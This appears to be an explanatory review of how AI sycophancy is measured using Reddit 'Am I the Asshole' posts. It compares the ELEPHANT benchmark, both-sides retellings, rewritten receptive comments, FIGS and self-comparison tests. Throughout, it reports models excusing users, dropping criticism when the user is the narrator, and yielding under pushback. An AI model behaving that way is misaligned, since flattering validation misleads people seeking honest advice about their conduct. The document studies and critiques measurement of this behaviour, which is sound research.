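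The share of wrong verdicts could be lower or higher than 27%. If 27% of people cleared the poster on every post, a majority could still agree with every top comment. But the experiment left out posts where the model had excused the poster, and people might disagree with the top comment more often on those. In the extreme case where 27% of the verdicts were wrong and the model excused all of those posters, the 42% would fall to about 21%.

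Votes may also exaggerate how much commenters agree with the top comment. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* counted verdicts in 54,827 comments instead of counting votes, partly because votes tend to concentrate on the majority or official verdict.

Its experiment shows that other people's verdicts can influence someone's judgment. The 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas from the subreddit, and some then saw how commenters had split. In that group, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning the participant changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% among participants who saw nothing about others' views. The figure was 27.3% among those who learned they were in the minority. Reddit voters who can see the leading comments may react similarly. An evaluator could reduce this problem by counting the verdicts in individual comments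 and using only posts where nearly all commenters blame the poster.

That would not remove biases that most commenters share. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) studied 126,716 comments where the gender and age of both commenter and poster were known, and linked the verdicts to bias between groups. In the first version of ELEPHANT, models were more likely to excuse posters whom commenters had blamed if the posters mentioned a husband or boyfriend than if they mentioned a wife or girlfriend. This difference may come from bias in the models or in the commenters, and we can't determine which from a test that treats the top comment as the truth.

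### Asking about both sides of a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues accept that a model may disagree with Reddit because it follows different norms, so they test it on both sides of the same conflict. They took 1,591 posts where the verdict cleared the poster and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. Each model then gave a one-word verdict on each version. A model with consistent norms should clear only one of the two people, but it can be either one.

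On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

This is a better test because the model doesn't have to agree with Reddit about who was wrong. But it still assumes that one person was wrong. If a couple argue about where to spend Christmas and neither has behaved badly, it is reasonable to clear both.

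Models' verdicts also depend on how a story is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from the subreddit. Retelling a post in a different voice, without changing the conflict or whose side it described, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Trivial edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5%. The verdicts were least stable when the model had originally blamed nobody. Some of the pairs where a model clears both people may therefore reflect unstable judgment rather than flattery.

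General leniency can produce the same result. A model that cleared 70% of people at random would clear both sides in 49% of pairs. Its advice would be useless, but it would be no more lenient towards its users than towards anyone else.

The retold stories are another source of error. In a five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Alexis Wang (2026) found that 52% of them had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 points. For example, if a retelling leaves out the insult that started a quarrel, a model that clears the person who gave the insult may be judging correctly on what it was told.

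### When considerate criticism counts as sycophancy

A Reddit comment can reach the right verdict and still be a poor example of how to give advice. One top comment to a parent who had replaced a child's dog without telling the child ends with "Grow up and be a damn parent." A model that made the same criticism more kindly could get a worse sycophancy score than the commenter.

Isley and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the top comments to be more receptive. A receptive reply shows that the writer has considered the other person's view, even while disagreeing with it. The rewritten comments kept their original verdict in 97.9% of cases, but they scored much higher on sycophancy, and the judge marked nearly all of them as validating.

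The result is partly due to the rewriting instructions, which asked for the kind of acknowledgement that the judge counts as validation. But it still supports the criticism, because it shows that a reply can tell someone they were wrong and still score as sycophantic. The size of the increase doesn't apply directly to ELEPHANT, because Isley and colleagues changed the judge's instructions and added a measure of positivity from another test.

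The tone of the human comments directly affects a model's score. Suppose a model validates the poster in 70% of its replies and the human comments do so in 20%, which gives the model a score of 50 points. If politer comments with the same verdicts validated the poster 90% of the time, the model would score −20.

The 200 participants also compared original replies with receptive versions that still blamed the poster. Each person saw five posts from a pool of 100. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Models' replies gained only 0.13 points, probably because most were already considerate. Participants who themselves blamed the poster rated the rewritten human comments 1.66 points higher, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain the preference.

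Cheng and colleagues would probably reply that people's preferences are weak evidence, because people often prefer sycophantic answers. They cite research in which people became less likely to take responsibility and apologise after a model validated their actions. Isley and colleagues partly avoid this objection by comparing replies with the same verdict, but they only measured preferences. A stronger test would compare how likely people are to apologise after considerate criticism and after blunt criticism.

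The two groups may disagree less than their papers suggest. Cheng and colleagues say that validation is sometimes appropriate and that how a model should ideally behave remains an open question. They also warn that Reddit's judgments reflect Western, especially American, norms.

Testing both sides of a conflict addresses the criticism for verdicts but not for tone. Models validated both people in 60% of pairs, but a good mediator might do that too while still telling one of them that they were wrong. The 48% figure for verdicts is therefore better evidence of sycophancy than the 60% figure or the 46-point gap with human comments.

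The baseline matters even more when developers train on it. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to affirm users only when the human replies did. On posts where the verdict blamed the poster, the model's excess validation fell from 58 points to 21. The drop may be a real improvement, but training on blunt comments could also make a model blunt.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring sycophancy and appropriate validation separately. Suppose someone says their friends humiliated them for believing the earth is flat. A model should say the earth is round and acknowledge the humiliation. It fails on sycophancy if it agrees with the belief, and on validation if it only lectures about physics.

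The test consists of 500 simulated conversations. The eight models tended to give in as the user kept pushing, or to become cold when told to prioritise accuracy. One language model plays the user and another grades the conversation without using a forum reply as the reference. The grader's standard for appropriate warmth therefore replaces that of Reddit users, and it could be wrong in other ways.

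### Comparing a model with itself

Evaluators can also avoid depending on Reddit's verdicts by checking whether a model judges the same behaviour differently when the user is the person responsible. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) argue that a gap between models and human replies may reflect a general difference in values, not sycophancy. They asked seven models to evaluate "the narrator's actions" in 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, then sent each model the same posts as if the user had written them.

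The models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their critical judgments when they addressed the user. Changes in the other direction were much rarer. Information about the user's recent mood increased the rate of dropped judgments for most models, by 17 to 25 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Forum replies are a poor baseline for this effect because commenters often know nothing about a poster's mood beyond what they read in the post.

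Isley and colleagues made a similar comparison but found almost no sycophancy in newer models. They gave a model 1 point if it blamed the user more when the story was told in the third person, 0 if it blamed the user less, and 0.5 if its judgment stayed the same. An average of 0.5 therefore means no overall tendency to favour the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

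The newer models may be better, but the methods also differ. Li, Menon and colleagues asked for an evaluation in the first condition and gave no instructions in the second, so some criticism may have disappeared because they didn't ask for it. Prompt differences can have a large effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict in three different ways, a model gave the same verdict all three times in only 35.7% of cases.

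The newer models' good scores also depend on how users phrase their requests. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so it began to favour the user. The score was 0.48 when it wrote its answer first and then revised only the tone. A model can therefore be considerate without changing its verdict, but just asking it to be considerate may change the verdict.

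Comparing a model's answers with each other can't show whether its advice is good. If its answers excused leaving rubbish in a tree no matter who did it, the comparison would show no sycophancy. To catch the bad advice, an evaluator still needs a standard from outside the model. For everyday quarrels, this means asking people, preferably a broader group than the voters on one subreddit.
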